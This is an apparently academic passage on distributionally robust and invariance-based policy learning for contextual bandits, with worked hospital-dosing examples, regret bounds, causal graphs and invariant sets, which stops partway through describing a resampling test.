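Blanchet and colleagues put one ball around the joint distribution of contexts and rewards, so the worst case can use the whole radius on whichever change lowers the policy's value most. *Factored DRO* (Mu et al., 2022) instead uses separate KL balls for the contexts and the rewards. An analyst who expects very different patients but similar responses can then choose a large radius for the contexts and a small one for the rewards.

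In their work on concept drift, Wang and colleagues let only the rewards change. They see no need to guard against the worst-case context shift, since an analyst can usually correct for context shift. The worst case over rewards alone is milder than the worst case over a joint ball of the same radius, because the joint ball also contains changes in the patient mix.

The earlier example of severe and mild cases shows how much the choice matters. Half of the patients have severe cases. Treatment cures half of the severe cases and all of the mild ones.

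| What may change | Worst-case recovery if everyone is treated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Patient mix only, radius 0.1 | 64% |
| Responses only, radius 0.1 | 64% |
| Both jointly, radius 0.1 in total | 54% |
| Both, each with its own radius of 0.1 | 48% |

The hospital where 90 per cent of patients were severe cases has a divergence of 0.37, which puts it outside the ball for the patient mix. Its recovery rate of 55 per cent can therefore be below the minimum of 64 per cent within the ball.

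A KL ball also excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome that had zero probability under P₀. Mild patients always recovered in the example, so they still always recover in the worst case. A hospital that admits a kind of patient absent from the original population is at infinite KL divergence from P₀, so no finite radius covers it.

Distances based on transport costs avoid this problem. The analyst assigns a transport cost to turning one kind of case into another, and the distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning the first into the second. Shen and colleagues (2024) used squared distances as the transport costs for contexts and rewards separately. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, allow almost any transport costs.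 They point out that two changes in a patient's state can be the same size numerically but differ greatly in clinical importance, and a suitable transport cost can reflect this. If changing a recovery into a failure has a transport cost of 1 and the radius is 0.05, the worst case lowers every group's recovery rate by 5 percentage points, including the mild patients'.

### When caution changes the decision

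A lower worst-case value is a reason for a hospital to choose a different policy only if the ranking of policies also changes. Whether the ranking changes depends on the rewards and the permitted policies.

Suppose first that rewards are normally distributed. A treatment with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has a worst-case value of μ − σ√(2δ) under the joint KL ball of radius δ. Let treatment A have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and treatment B have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case value is 0.55 for A and 0.71 for B, so the robust choice is B. The choice switches from A to B at a radius of about 0.03. In a three-action simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, the robust policy likewise chose the noisiest action less often than the ordinary policy did.

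This preference for predictable treatments may suit some hospitals, but it is questionable protection against a change of hospital. It can favor a treatment whose outcomes vary little within each hospital but whose average differs a lot between hospitals over one whose outcomes vary widely around the same average everywhere.

If the reward is simply success or failure, the joint ball never changes the ranking of policies, because a policy's worst case depends only on its success rate and never falls as that rate rises. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary one, whatever the radius. This explains two results from Luong and colleagues, who included the joint KL method as a comparison. On data about clicks in an online shop, every radius they tried produced the same decision tree, and on data from a stroke trial, all the radii tied in validation.

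If the policy class is unrestricted, the same policy is best for every patient mix, so a change in mix alone does not affect the choice of policy.

Robust learning is more useful when the policy class is narrow. In the earlier example, a hospital with 80 per cent young patients must treat everyone or nobody, and treatment helps the young but harms the old. Treating nobody becomes better when the young make up less than two-thirds of patients, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.049 from the original mix. An analyst using robust learning with any larger radius would therefore treat nobody. This would protect the hospital where only 40 per cent of patients are young, even though its divergence is much larger, at 0.38. However, the original hospital would lose the average benefit of 0.4 per patient that it gets from treating everyone.

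### How much data robust learning needs

Robust learning can need nearly as little data as ordinary policy learning. Blanchet and colleagues prove that their method's robust regret, the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and that of the learned policy, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that no method can improve on this rate in general. They assume that the logging probabilities are known and that the data cover every action.

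Hospitals rarely know these probabilities. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) therefore combined the joint KL ball with the doubly robust estimator. The dual formula contains the average of exp(−R/λ) instead of R, so they apply the doubly robust correction to that transformed reward. This preserves the 1/√n rate under much the same condition on the two models as in ordinary policy learning. Double robustness is unrelated to robustness against a change of environment. As Blanchet and colleagues stress, it protects only against errors in the analyst's models.

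Letting only the rewards change makes the computation harder, because the best λ then varies with both the context and the policy. Wang and colleagues solve the problem once for each action instead of once for each policy, since any policy's choice for a given patient is one of those actions. Their method also reaches the 1/√n rate. In a simulation with 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, its policy had a worst-case value of 0.168, against 0.062 for the joint method. The advantage was small under random reward shifts of that size. Across 100 test sets with such shifts, the lowest average reward was 0.217 for their policy and 0.202 for the joint method.

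Most of these methods require coverage of every action, including actions that a good policy would never take. Luong and colleagues relax this by subtracting a penalty from the estimated worst-case reward of any action with few records in a given context. Their regret is of order C · √(log(k)/n), where k is the number of combinations of context and action. For a policy that picks one action in each context, the coverage coefficient is

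C = max over P′ of Σₓ P′(x) / √( P₀(x) · π₀(π*(x) | x) )

Here P′ ranges over the permitted patient mixes and π* is the best robust policy. The data need to cover only the actions π* takes, but they must include every context, because any context may become more common in the worst case.

Suppose that patients over 85 make up 1 per cent of the data and at most 20 per cent of any permitted mix, and that everyone had the same chance of receiving the right treatment. C is then 2.6 times as large as it would be without a shift, so the same guarantee requires about 6.6 times as many records. If the data contain nobody over 85, C is infinite. The analyst can therefore use transport costs to describe a hospital with new kinds of patients, but the guarantee for learning a policy does not cover that hospital.

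Mandal shows that regret can shrink faster than 1/√n when few patients have a treatment effect close to zero. Let τ(X) be the effect for a patient with context X. The margin condition states that

P( |τ(X)| ≤ t ) ≤ (t/c)^α

for small t and some constant c. A larger α means fewer close calls. Apart from logarithmic factors and errors in the two supporting models, the regret then shrinks like n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). With α = 1 this is n^(−2/3), so quadrupling the records divides the bound by 2.5 instead of 2. As α grows, the rate approaches 1/n.

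The worst-case value estimated from a sample is too optimistic on average by an amount of order 1/√n, which would hide any faster improvement. Mandal removes most of this error by estimating the dual variables, such as λ, on one part of the data and choosing the policy on another. The proof covers KL balls of any radius, but it requires a small radius for the χ² divergence, another common measure.

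The result also assumes that the policy class contains the best unrestricted rule, and Mandal's ball allows only the patient mix to change. Under those two conditions, the best unrestricted rule is optimal everywhere in the ball, so the robust and ordinary methods have the same target policy. The robust method can still add protection against estimation errors that mainly affect patients who are rare in the data.

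| Method | What may change | Coverage needed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | Contexts and rewards jointly | Every action, known probabilities | 1/√n |
| Kallus, Mao and colleagues | Contexts and rewards jointly | Every action | 1/√n with good enough models |
| Mu and colleagues | Contexts and rewards separately | Every context and action | √(log n / n) |
| Wang and colleagues | Rewards only | Every action | 1/√n |
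| Shen and colleagues | Both separately, by transport | Every context and action | 1/√n, larger with more possible reward values |
| Luong and colleagues | Both separately, by transport | Every context, but only the best robust policy's actions | 1/√n |
| Mandal | Contexts only | Every action | 1/√n, or faster with a margin |

### Worst cases over known hospitals

An analyst with records from several hospitals can replace the ball with a more concrete set, all mixtures of those hospitals, as Carranza and Athey do in their 2024 paper on data from multiple sources. A policy's value in a mixture is a weighted average of its values in the separate hospitals, so its lowest value over all mixtures is always its value in one of the hospitals.

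Carranza and Athey minimise the highest regret over the mixtures instead of maximising the lowest value, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients at hospital 1 recover with drug A and 31 per cent with drug B, while at hospital 2 the figures are 90 and 60 per cent. Drug B has the better worst-case value, but choosing it lowers the recovery rate at hospital 2 by 30 points. Drug A has a regret of at most one point on any mixture. Regret is the more sensible measure here, because hospital 1's patients do badly under either drug.

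Blanchet and colleagues considered a similar measure for the KL ball, comparing the learned policy with the best policy for each distribution. They rejected it because it does not fall to zero no matter how many records the analyst has. It does not fall to zero for hospital mixtures either. If the data come from dosing hospitals with g = 1 and g = −1, a policy that gains from the marker score at one hospital loses the same amount at the other, so the highest regret cannot fall below 0.564.

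Mandal gives a version for k known groups, whose shares may vary within a ball around their observed values while the mix of people within each group stays the same. The statistical error scales roughly as √(k log k / n). Errors in the supporting models depend most on the smallest groups, and Mandal advises collecting more data from those.

Optimizing for the worst case over named hospitals handles the merged dosing file better than pooling did. Pooling favoured the marker score because most of the records came from hospitals with g = 1. The worst case over mixtures of hospitals does not depend on those proportions, and it favours a policy that does not use the score and has a value of 0 in every hospital. This works only because the file includes hospitals with g = −1. If all the records came from hospitals with g = 1 and g = 2, every mixture would favour using the score.

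### Tests on welfare and stroke data

Mandal tested robust learning on artificial data modelled on GAIN, a Californian programme that gave welfare recipients job training. The training data contained 400 people from each of Riverside, San Diego and Tulare, and the test data 1,500 from each of Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles. The reward was employment. Mandal deliberately reversed the effect of education on the benefit of job training between the two datasets. Near the average level of schooling, each additional year raised that benefit by 8 to 12 percentage points in the first three counties and lowered it by 8 to 12 points in the test counties. For someone of average age with two more years of schooling than the county average, job training raised the chance of employment by 36 points in Riverside and reduced it by 17 points in Alameda.

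Over 12 runs, the most successful robust method did better than ordinary policy learning in the training counties and in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. This method guards against the worst case over any subpopulation making up at least 30 per cent of the whole. The improvement is encouraging, but the theory does not explain it. The experiment changed people's treatment effects, while Mandal's set keeps those fixed and allows only the mix of people to change. The method also did better in the training counties, where nothing had shifted, so some of its advantage probably comes from something other than robustness to shift.

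Luong and colleagues used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 people with suspected stroke to combinations of aspirin and heparin. Each person received a single treatment decision, as in the bandit model. They learned policies from 17,283 patients and tested them on 2,002 from Australia, Austria, Czechia and the Netherlands. The policies could use only whether a patient was 70 or older and whether they were fully conscious. A limit on heparin use linked the decisions for different patients, so the best policy could depend on the patient mix. The reward was being alive and independent after six months.

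| | Robust policy | Same method with both radii set to zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 37.6% | 32.0% | 5.5 |
| Austria | 43.2% | 25.3% | 17.9 |
| Czechia | 44.1% | 41.3% | 2.9 |
| Netherlands | 48.6% | 46.7% | 1.9 |
| Average of the four | 43.4% | 36.3% | 7.1 |

The 90 per cent interval for the average difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 points, so the robust policy did better on these data. But almost two-thirds of the average gain comes from Austria, which supplied 229 patients from eight hospitals. Without Austria, the average gain would be 3.4 points. In Czechia, whose patient mix differed most from that of the training countries, the gain was only 2.9 points. In Australia, a standard importance-weighting method beat the robust policy by 5 points.

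It is also unclear why the robust policy did better. In validation, most of the 36 combinations of settings tied with the zero-radius version at 45.7 per cent. The combination that Luong and colleagues selected scored 46.6 per cent, while others scored as low as 44.9. Its reward radius subtracts 5 points from every treatment's score, which leaves comparisons between treatments unchanged. The radius could have affected the policy only because the method raises negative scores to zero. The experiment is therefore limited evidence that guarding against reward shift helps.

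### How large should the radius be?

All of these guarantees take the radius as given. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends substantially on it, since a small radius has almost no effect and a large one makes the policy too cautious. Mandal lists how to choose the radius as an open problem and suggests basing it on a small sample from the new population or on the differences observed between existing sites.

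Blanchet and colleagues propose two ways to choose how large a shift to guard against. The first is to measure how far existing environments lie from one another, which is reasonable if the new environment differs from them in a similar way. Luong and colleagues did something similar for the patient mix in the stroke trial. They calculated how far individual training countries lay from the pooled data, took the 90th percentile as a reference, and used validation to choose a multiple of it.

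The second way to choose the radius is to decide how much guaranteed performance the hospital is willing to give up, then use the largest radius within that limit. If the hospital accepts a fall in the guaranteed success rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the radius is about 0.028. This shows how much protection is possible within the limit, but not how different the next hospital will be.

Critics of worst-case methods object that such extreme changes are unlikely and that planning for them needlessly lowers performance. Defenders reply that the worst case is only a lower limit on the policy's value. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the policy does better than its guarantee if the environment changes less than feared, or in a less harmful direction. They add that if nothing changes, the hospital loses less than its budget, because the robust policy's value in the original environment is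 higher than its worst-case value.

If the change is larger than the radius allows, the hospital can do worse with the robust policy than with the ordinary one, although they also argue that the ordinary policy would have been much worse. In the example with treatments A and B, the hospital with the robust policy chooses B because its results vary less. If B's average falls sharply at the new hospital and A's does not, the ordinary policy's choice, A, would have been better.

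The strongest argument for a ball is that the analyst does not need to know how hospitals differ. Blanchet and colleagues describe the hidden cultural, political and environmental factors behind reward shift as "unknown unknowns", which nobody can model in advance. But the ball must be centered on a correct estimate. Mandal notes that if an unrecorded factor influenced the logged treatments, the estimate is incorrect and the method guards against the wrong set of distributions.

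### The dosing example again

In the dosing example, the marker score predicts fast clearance of the drug at hospital 1, where g = 1, and slow clearance at hospitals where g = −1. A KL ball around hospital 1 needs a radius of 2 to include the hospitals where g = −1.

1. The rewards under the two doses differ by 2U, so together they reveal the hidden clearance speed U.
2. Given U, the score is normal with variance 1. Its mean is U at hospital 1 and −U where g = −1.
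3. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference between their means, which here is (2U)²/2 = 2U².
4. The average of U² is 1, so the total divergence is 2.

A radius of 2 is too large to give a useful guarantee. It exceeds ln 5, or about 1.61, so it would let an 80 per cent success rate fall to zero. Wang and colleagues' method rules out such a radius for that success rate, because it assumes the ball is too small for the worst possible outcome to become certain.

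Even a radius of 2 would not change the decision. For normally distributed rewards, the robust policy of Blanchet and colleagues subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance from each action's mean reward, then chooses the action with the highest result. Among hospital 1's patients with score x, the mean reward is x/2 for the high dose and −x/2 for the low dose, and the rewards for both doses have a variance of 1.5. The two penalties are therefore equal at every radius, so the robust policy gives the high dose when the score is positive, as the ordinary policy does.

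A ball wide enough to include the hospital with g = −1 also includes many others. In one, patients' average clearance speed is two units lower, and giving everyone the high dose has a value of −2. The worst-case value of that policy over the whole ball is −2.83, compared with −2.00 for the rule that uses the marker score. The rule therefore looks safer by this criterion, although it does harm wherever g is negative.

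The ranking reverses if the set contains only hospitals that differ in g. Giving everyone the high dose then has value 0 in every hospital, while the rule's value can fall to almost −0.80. To justify that smaller set, the analyst must assume that the relation between the score and clearance speed can change between hospitals, but that the distribution of clearance speed and the effect of the drug stay the same.

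## What must stay the same for a policy to work in an unseen environment?

In the dosing example, a worst-case criterion led to the safer policy only after the analyst assumed that the only relevant difference between hospitals is how the marker score relates to clearance speed. Any guarantee for a hospital without outcome data needs such an assumption. Suppose that at every hospital in the records, 70 per cent of certain patients recover with a drug and 60 per cent recover without it, but at the next hospital these rates may be the same or swapped. A policy that treats a fraction p of these patients has a recovery rate of 0.6 + 0.1p if the rates are the same and 0.7 − 0.1p if they are swapped. These two results always average 0.65, so no policy has a worst case above 65 per cent, which the hospital could achieve by tossing a coin for each patient. Records from more hospitals would not raise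 this limit as long as the swap remained possible.

The same difficulty arises in domain generalisation, where a predictor is trained on data from several environments for use in another that has supplied none. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that generalising to arbitrary environments is impossible, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) concludes that one must assume the training and test environments share some statistical regularity. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) says the interesting question is which strong assumption is most useful in a given setting. One of its examples is a study of birth rates in different countries. If the recorded variables, such as GDP and education, include everything through which the country affects the birth rate, it is reasonable to assume that birth rates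 depend on those variables in the same way everywhere.

### What the environments may change

Saengkyongam and colleagues make a similar assumption for policies in their structural equations. The equations for the hidden factors U and the recorded context X can differ between hospitals, but the equation for the reward stays the same. The analyst has data from some environments and wants the policy with the highest worst-case value across all environments, including those that supplied no data.

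The analyst does not need to know the equations or which variables the environments affect. Researchers who study transportability, by contrast, usually start from a known causal diagram and known differences between populations, and ask whether an effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. In place of that knowledge, Saengkyongam and colleagues have to assume that whatever is stable across the observed hospitals is also stable at the new one.

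The assumption that every context can occur in every environment, known as full support, applies here too. A new hospital may have far more 80-year-olds than the others, but it can't have a kind of patient that the others never see.

### Causal graphs and blocked paths

A causal graph shows which variables influence which. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Saengkyongam and colleagues add a node for the environment, e, with arrows to the variables whose equations differ between environments. In the dosing example, U is clearance speed, X₁ the marker score, X₂ body weight, A the dose and R the reward, and the arrows are:

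- e → X₁ ← U, because the score depends on clearance speed in a way that varies between hospitals
- e → X₂, because average weight varies
- X₁ → A and X₂ → A, because the policy may use both variables
- X₂ → R, U → R and A → R, because weight, clearance speed and dose all affect the reward

A path is a chain of arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Two nodes may be statistically related if there is an open path between them. Knowing the values of a set of variables S blocks a path in either of these cases:

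1. The path runs through a member of S, in the form B → C → D or B ← C → D, where C is in S.
2. The path contains a collider, a variable C with both arrows pointing into it (B → C ← D), and S contains neither C nor anything that C influences, directly or indirectly.

If S blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them. The two are then independent given S.

Clearance speed, U, has the same distribution at every dosing hospital, so knowing only where a patient was treated doesn't help predict it. But the score is a collider, so conditioning on it makes hospital and clearance speed dependent. With standard normal noise, for example, a score of 2 implies an average U of 1 where g = 1 and of −1 where g = −1.

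### Invariant sets

A set S of context variables is invariant if it d-separates the environment from the reward when the policy uses only the variables in S. If doctors based the dose on the marker score, the hospital would affect the reward through e → X₁ → A → R, even for patients of the same weight. The definition excludes such paths by removing the arrows into A from all variables outside S.

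| Variables the policy uses | Open paths from e to R | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | e → X₂ → R | No |
| X₁ | e → X₁ ← U → R and e → X₂ → R | No |
| X₂ | None | Yes |
| X₁ and X₂ | e → X₁ ← U → R | No |

Conditioning on a patient's weight (X₂) blocks both paths through it, the direct one and the one through the dose. The path through the marker score (X₁) is already blocked because X₁ is a collider on it. Adding X₁ to any conditioning set opens that path, and no other variable in the data can close it because U is unrecorded.

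For patients of weight x₂, the expected reward at every hospital is b₀x₂ under action 0 and b₁x₂ under action 1. For patients who also have score x₁, the expected reward under action 0 is b₀x₂ + g·x₁/(g² + 1), which changes with g.

A variable doesn't have to cause the reward to belong to an invariant set. Suppose a laboratory test, X₃ := U + ε₃, measures clearance speed with the same accuracy at every hospital. Like the marker score, it has no effect on the reward and is useful only as a clue to U. But there is no arrow from e to X₃, so weight and the laboratory test form an invariant set. If weight has no effect on the reward, as in the earlier calculations, a rule that gives the high dose when X₃ is positive has a value of 0.564 at every hospital.

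The marker score is unusable because the environment acts on it directly and it shares a hidden cause with the reward. Weight has only the first of these properties and the laboratory test only the second, so both are safe to use. Saengkyongam and colleagues call variables with both properties, and everything those variables influence, strongly non-d-invariant. A shorter name for these variables is unstable variables.

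### The guarantee for invariant policies

Let Q(x_S, a) be the expected reward of action a for patients whose variables in an invariant set S have the values x_S. Because S is invariant, Q is the same in every environment, so the earlier proof that merging records can be enough also applies with x_S in place of the full context. Among policies that use only S, the one that always picks the action with the highest Q(x_S, a) is best at every hospital.

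Now let π* be the policy with the highest total value over the observed environments, among all policies that use only an invariant set. Theorem 1 of Saengkyongam and colleagues compares π* with other policies in environments that the analyst has never seen. If at least one invariant set exists, then for every environment e and every action a,

V_e(π*) ≥ V_e(always a)

Each hospital that adopts π* therefore does at least as well as it would by giving all its patients the single treatment that is best for them overall. This guarantee is modest, because the hospital's clinicians may already do better than any fixed treatment. Where g = −1, doctors who had learned what the marker score means locally could achieve 0.564 by using it, while a policy that ignores all clues to clearance speed achieves 0.

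The theorem's stronger claim concerns the worst case. For every policy π, including those that use the whole context,

min_e V_e(π*) ≥ min_e V_e(π)

where min_e is the lowest value over all environments. This requires two further conditions:

- Every hidden variable acts directly on the reward.
- For every environment e, there is an environment f with the same distribution of contexts in which the unstable variables carry no information about the hidden ones.

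A policy that always chooses a ignores the context, so it counts as a policy that uses only S. π* is the best of those policies at every hospital, so it does at least as well as any fixed action. The proof of the worst-case claim takes five steps.

1. If every hidden variable acts directly on the reward, there is one invariant set, S, that contains all the others. Extra stable information cannot reduce the best achievable value, so V_e(π*) is the average of maxₐ Q(x_S, a) over the patients of e.
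2. Take any other policy π and any environment e. The second condition supplies an environment f with the same contexts and uninformative unstable variables.
3. In f, the unstable variables add nothing to what x_S and the action reveal about the reward. For a patient with context x, the expected reward of π is therefore Σₐ π(a | x) Q(x_S, a), which cannot exceed maxₐ Q(x_S, a).
4. Because e and f have the same contexts, averaging over patients gives V_f(π) ≤ V_e(π*).
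5. The lowest value of π is at most V_f(π), and hence at most V_e(π*). This is true for every e, including the environment where π* does worst.

### How demanding are the conditions?

The result extends from observed hospitals to unseen ones because of full support. Maximising the value at the observed hospitals forces π* to choose the best action only for contexts that occur there. If none of those hospitals had treated anyone over 150 kilograms, π* could give such patients any dose without lowering its value at those hospitals, and there would be no guarantee for a hospital with many such patients. The proof in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) has the same limit for prediction, since a predictor based on stable causes is optimal only for values of those causes that appear in the training data.

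Requiring every hidden variable to act directly on the reward prevents ties between competing sets. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct an example in which hidden variables influence the context but not the reward. Two pairs of context variables are invariant, but no larger set is. One pair might work better at the observed hospitals and the other at a new one, and nobody could tell this from the data in advance. The comparison with fixed actions still holds in this case, but the worst-case claim does not. Medical records could easily violate the condition, for example if a laboratory's choice of equipment affects several test results but not recovery.

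The condition about the unstable variables is stronger than it looks. In the dosing example, a set of hospitals that differ only in g and average weight does not satisfy it. The condition requires hospitals where g = 0, so that the marker score gives no information about clearance speed. When the score's noise has variance 1, the score itself has variance g² + 1, which is 2 at a hospital with g = 1 and 1 at a hospital with g = 0. For the second hospital to have the same contexts as the first, as the condition requires, its noise would need a variance of 2. The model allows this because an environment may change the whole equation for X₁.

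The contexts have to match because weight also affects the reward. If the only hospitals with an uninformative score had patients whose weights suited the drug, every policy would do well there. A policy that relied on the score could then lose some reward at those hospitals without lowering its worst-case value, and gain reward at others.

If the score is useless in even one hospital, a policy cannot improve its worst-case performance by using it. The condition does not require a hospital where the score's meaning is reversed.

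Theorem 1 also assumes that the analyst knows which sets are invariant and has unlimited data. For finite data, Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that their estimate of Q converges to the true value as the sample grows, if every action has at least some minimum probability in the records. Their result does not include a rate of convergence, unlike the results on distributionally robust learning.

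### What does it cost to ignore unstable variables?

If the marker score is informative at every hospital, ignoring it can lower a policy's value. Suppose that weight has no effect on the reward and that g lies between 0.5 and 2 at every hospital. By the earlier formula, the rule that gives the high dose when the score is positive has a value of at least 0.357 at every hospital, while a policy that ignores the score has a value of 0. The score is still unstable by the definition above, since the strength of its relation to clearance speed varies, but using it is better at every hospital because the direction of that relation stays the same.

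This advantage depends on knowing the range of g. If some hospital had g = −0.5, the same rule would lose 0.357 there. A hospital that relies on the marker score therefore assumes that the relation never reverses.

The loss in value is smaller when stable variables contain much of the same information. Suppose the records include the laboratory test X₃ as well as the marker score, and an analyst learns a policy from a hospital with g = 1. The best policy there gives the high dose when X₁ + X₃ is positive. At a hospital with a different g, that policy's value is √(2/π) · (g + 1)/√((g + 1)² + 2).

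| g at the new hospital | Laboratory test only | Test and marker score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.651 |
| 0 | 0.564 | 0.461 |
| −1 | 0.564 | 0 |

Leaving out the score lowers the average reward per patient by 0.087 at the original hospital and raises it by 0.564 where g = −1. The policies with and without the score do equally well when g is about 0.41. When a good stable measure is available, the score is worth using only if it is fairly reliable everywhere.

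Theorem 1 treats each set of variables as either invariant or not, so it makes no allowance for a variable that changes only slightly. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that policies could trade some stability for accuracy, as some prediction methods already do. Another option is to keep learning after deployment. *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026) studies bandits with linear rewards that change over time. Its method learns the stable part of the reward model from past data, so it has to relearn only the rest. Given enough past data, its regret grows with the number of unstable dimensions instead of the total number.

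### When only the treatment effect is stable

Assuming that the reward equation is the same in every environment rules out many ordinary differences between hospitals. If one hospital has better nursing that is not part of X or U, the graph must include an arrow from e directly to R. Nothing can block a single-arrow path, so no invariant set exists and Theorem 1 does not apply. The best treatment may still be the same in every hospital, as in the earlier nursing example.

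Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore require only that the differences in mean reward between actions stay the same. Their opening example has two environments, e = 1 and e = −1, and a treatment that a patient either receives (A = 1) or does not (A = 0):

- U := ε_U
- X := e · U + ε_X
- R := 2e + X + U + A · (1 + X) + ε_R

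All the noise terms are standard normal. Among patients with context x, the average of U is e · x/2, so their expected reward without treatment is 2e + x + e · x/2. Treatment adds 1 + x in both environments.

| Context x | e = 1, untreated | e = 1, treated | e = −1, untreated | e = −1, treated | Effect in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
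| −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

The best policy in both environments is to treat patients when x is above −1. On average, it gains 1.20 per patient over treating nobody, while treating everyone gains 1.00. But the best policy's average reward is 3.20 in one environment and −0.80 in the other.

The relation between X and U reverses between the environments, as it does between the dosing hospitals. The reversal does no harm here because U adds the same amount to the reward with or without treatment, whereas in the dosing example U helps patients on one dose and hurts them on the other.

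The general definition uses a reference action, a₀, such as giving no treatment. The effect of action a in environment e, for patients with values x_S, is

τ_e(x_S, a) = E_e[R | x_S, do(a)] − E_e[R | x_S, do(a₀)]

A set S is effect-invariant if τ_e is the same function in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to splitting the mean reward into two parts:

E_e[R | x_S, do(a)] = ψ(x_S, a) + ν_e(x_S)

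Here ψ is the stable treatment effect, which is zero for the reference action, and ν_e is a baseline that can differ between hospitals in any way. The baseline is the same for every action, so subtracting one action's reward from another's removes it, and the best action depends only on ψ. In the example, ψ(x, 1) is 1 + x and ν_e(x) is 2e + x + e · x/2.

Every invariant set is also effect-invariant, but many sets are only effect-invariant. If the level of nursing in the dosing example differed between hospitals and added a different constant to all rewards at each one, weight would no longer form an invariant set. It would still be effect-invariant, because each hospital's constant affects the rewards of both doses equally.

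### A guarantee based on stable effects

The theorem in the 2023 paper applies when the new hospital has supplied its patients' contexts but no outcomes. For each effect-invariant set, the analyst learns which action has the largest effect for each x_S, then averages that largest effect over the new hospital's patients. The policy π̂ uses the set with the highest average and does at least as well at the new hospital as any fixed action.

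The theorem also has a worst-case part, which measures each policy by its gain over the reference action:

G_e(π) = V_e(π) − V_e(always a₀)

Measuring the gain removes differences in baseline reward that no policy can change. The worst case covers all environments with the same context distribution as the new hospital, because the analyst cannot tell these apart without outcomes. The lowest gain of π̂ over those environments is at least as high as that of any other policy.

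Both parts assume full support and the existence of an effect-invariant set. They also assume that any set whose effects are stable across the observed hospitals has the same effects in the new setting. The worst-case part also requires at least one environment with the new hospital's contexts where the best effect given the full context is no larger than the best effect given some effect-invariant set. In that environment, no policy can gain more than π̂. Since all environments with the new hospital's contexts share the same stable effects, π̂ has the same gain in each of them, so no other policy can have a higher worst-case gain.

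This last requirement has the same role as the uninformative marker score in Theorem 1, and it fails in the same circumstances. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which using two unstable variables is better than ignoring them, because their relation to a hidden factor varies only slightly, with coefficients between 0.9 and 1.

The 2023 theorem does not require every hidden variable to act directly on the reward. When choosing between two sets, one can use the new hospital's own contexts to find which has the larger average effect there. Under Theorem 1, this choice could depend only on the observed hospitals.

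### What makes treatment effects unstable?

Hidden variables that change the benefit of treatment remain a problem. Saengkyongam and colleagues write the reward as the sum of two terms, one that involves the action and is the same in every environment, and one that does not involve the action and can vary. They show that the recorded variables in the first term form an effect-invariant set if the hidden variables in that term are independent of them and have the same distribution in every environment. Hidden variables that appear only in the second term can differ freely between environments.

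The gene variant in the earlier example violates the requirement of equal distributions because it was common at one hospital and absent at the other. The marker score fails because the high dose's advantage among patients with the same score depends on g.

Differences in dosing, adherence or the recovery rate without treatment can also change a drug's effect. If 95 per cent of patients in a new hospital recover without the drug, it can raise recovery there by at most 5 points, even if it adds 10 points elsewhere.

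Whether an effect is stable also depends on how one measures it. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of death by a third at every hospital. Where 30 per cent of untreated patients die, it saves 10 patients in 100, but where 9 per cent die, it saves only 3. The difference in mean reward therefore varies between hospitals even though the relative effect is stable. If the drug's side effects were as bad as 5 deaths per 100 patients, only the first hospital should use it.

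An even weaker condition is that the best action for each x_S is the same in every environment, even if the size of its advantage varies. Saengkyongam and colleagues consider this condition but note that it is not enough for their theorem, because their method needs the sizes of the effects to compare different sets of variables at the new hospital.

An effect can also be stable in the records but not elsewhere. If all the dosing records came from hospitals with g = 1, the high dose's advantage for patients with a given score and weight would be the same at each hospital. Score and weight together would then appear to be an effect-invariant set, and the method would select them over weight alone because they appear to offer a larger gain. At a hospital with g = −1, the resulting policy would again give many patients the wrong dose.

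## Can the stable part be found from data, and does using it help?

The theorems in the previous section assume the stable sets of variables are known. An analyst who has only records from several hospitals must test each candidate set on those records. Saengkyongam and colleagues developed a test for invariant sets in their 2021 paper and one for effect-invariant sets in their 2023 paper.

### Why the raw records mislead

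Recorded rewards depend partly on how doctors chose treatments, so we can't reliably test candidate variables just by checking whether patients with the same values of them have different rewards at different hospitals. In the dosing example, body weight forms an invariant set and the marker score does not. If doctors used the score to choose doses, it affected the recorded rewards through the dose, and this effect differed between hospitals.

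Suppose weight has no effect on the reward, and doctors at two hospitals, with g = 1 and g = −1, follow the score 80 per cent of the time, giving the high dose when it is positive and the low dose when it is negative. The other 20 per cent of the time, they do the opposite. The average recorded reward is 0.8 × 0.564 − 0.2 × 0.564 = 0.339 at the first hospital and −0.339 at the second. Patients of the same weight do better at the first hospital, so a direct comparison would wrongly reject weight.

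Comparing only patients who received the high dose gives the same two averages. Most of these patients have positive scores, which are associated with fast clearance at one hospital and slow clearance at the other. Adding the score to the candidate set does not help either, because conditioning on the score opens the path through clearance speed.

### The test, step by step

The definition of an invariant set concerns policies that use only the variables in that set, so the analyst needs to know what the records would look like under such a policy, called the test policy. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by resampling.

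1. Choose a candidate set S and a test policy π_S that uses only the variables in S.
2. Give each record the weight π_S(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ), as in importance weighting.
3. From each hospital's records, draw a smaller sample without repeats, in which records with larger weights are more likely to appear.
4. Merge the samples and fit a model that predicts the reward from S.
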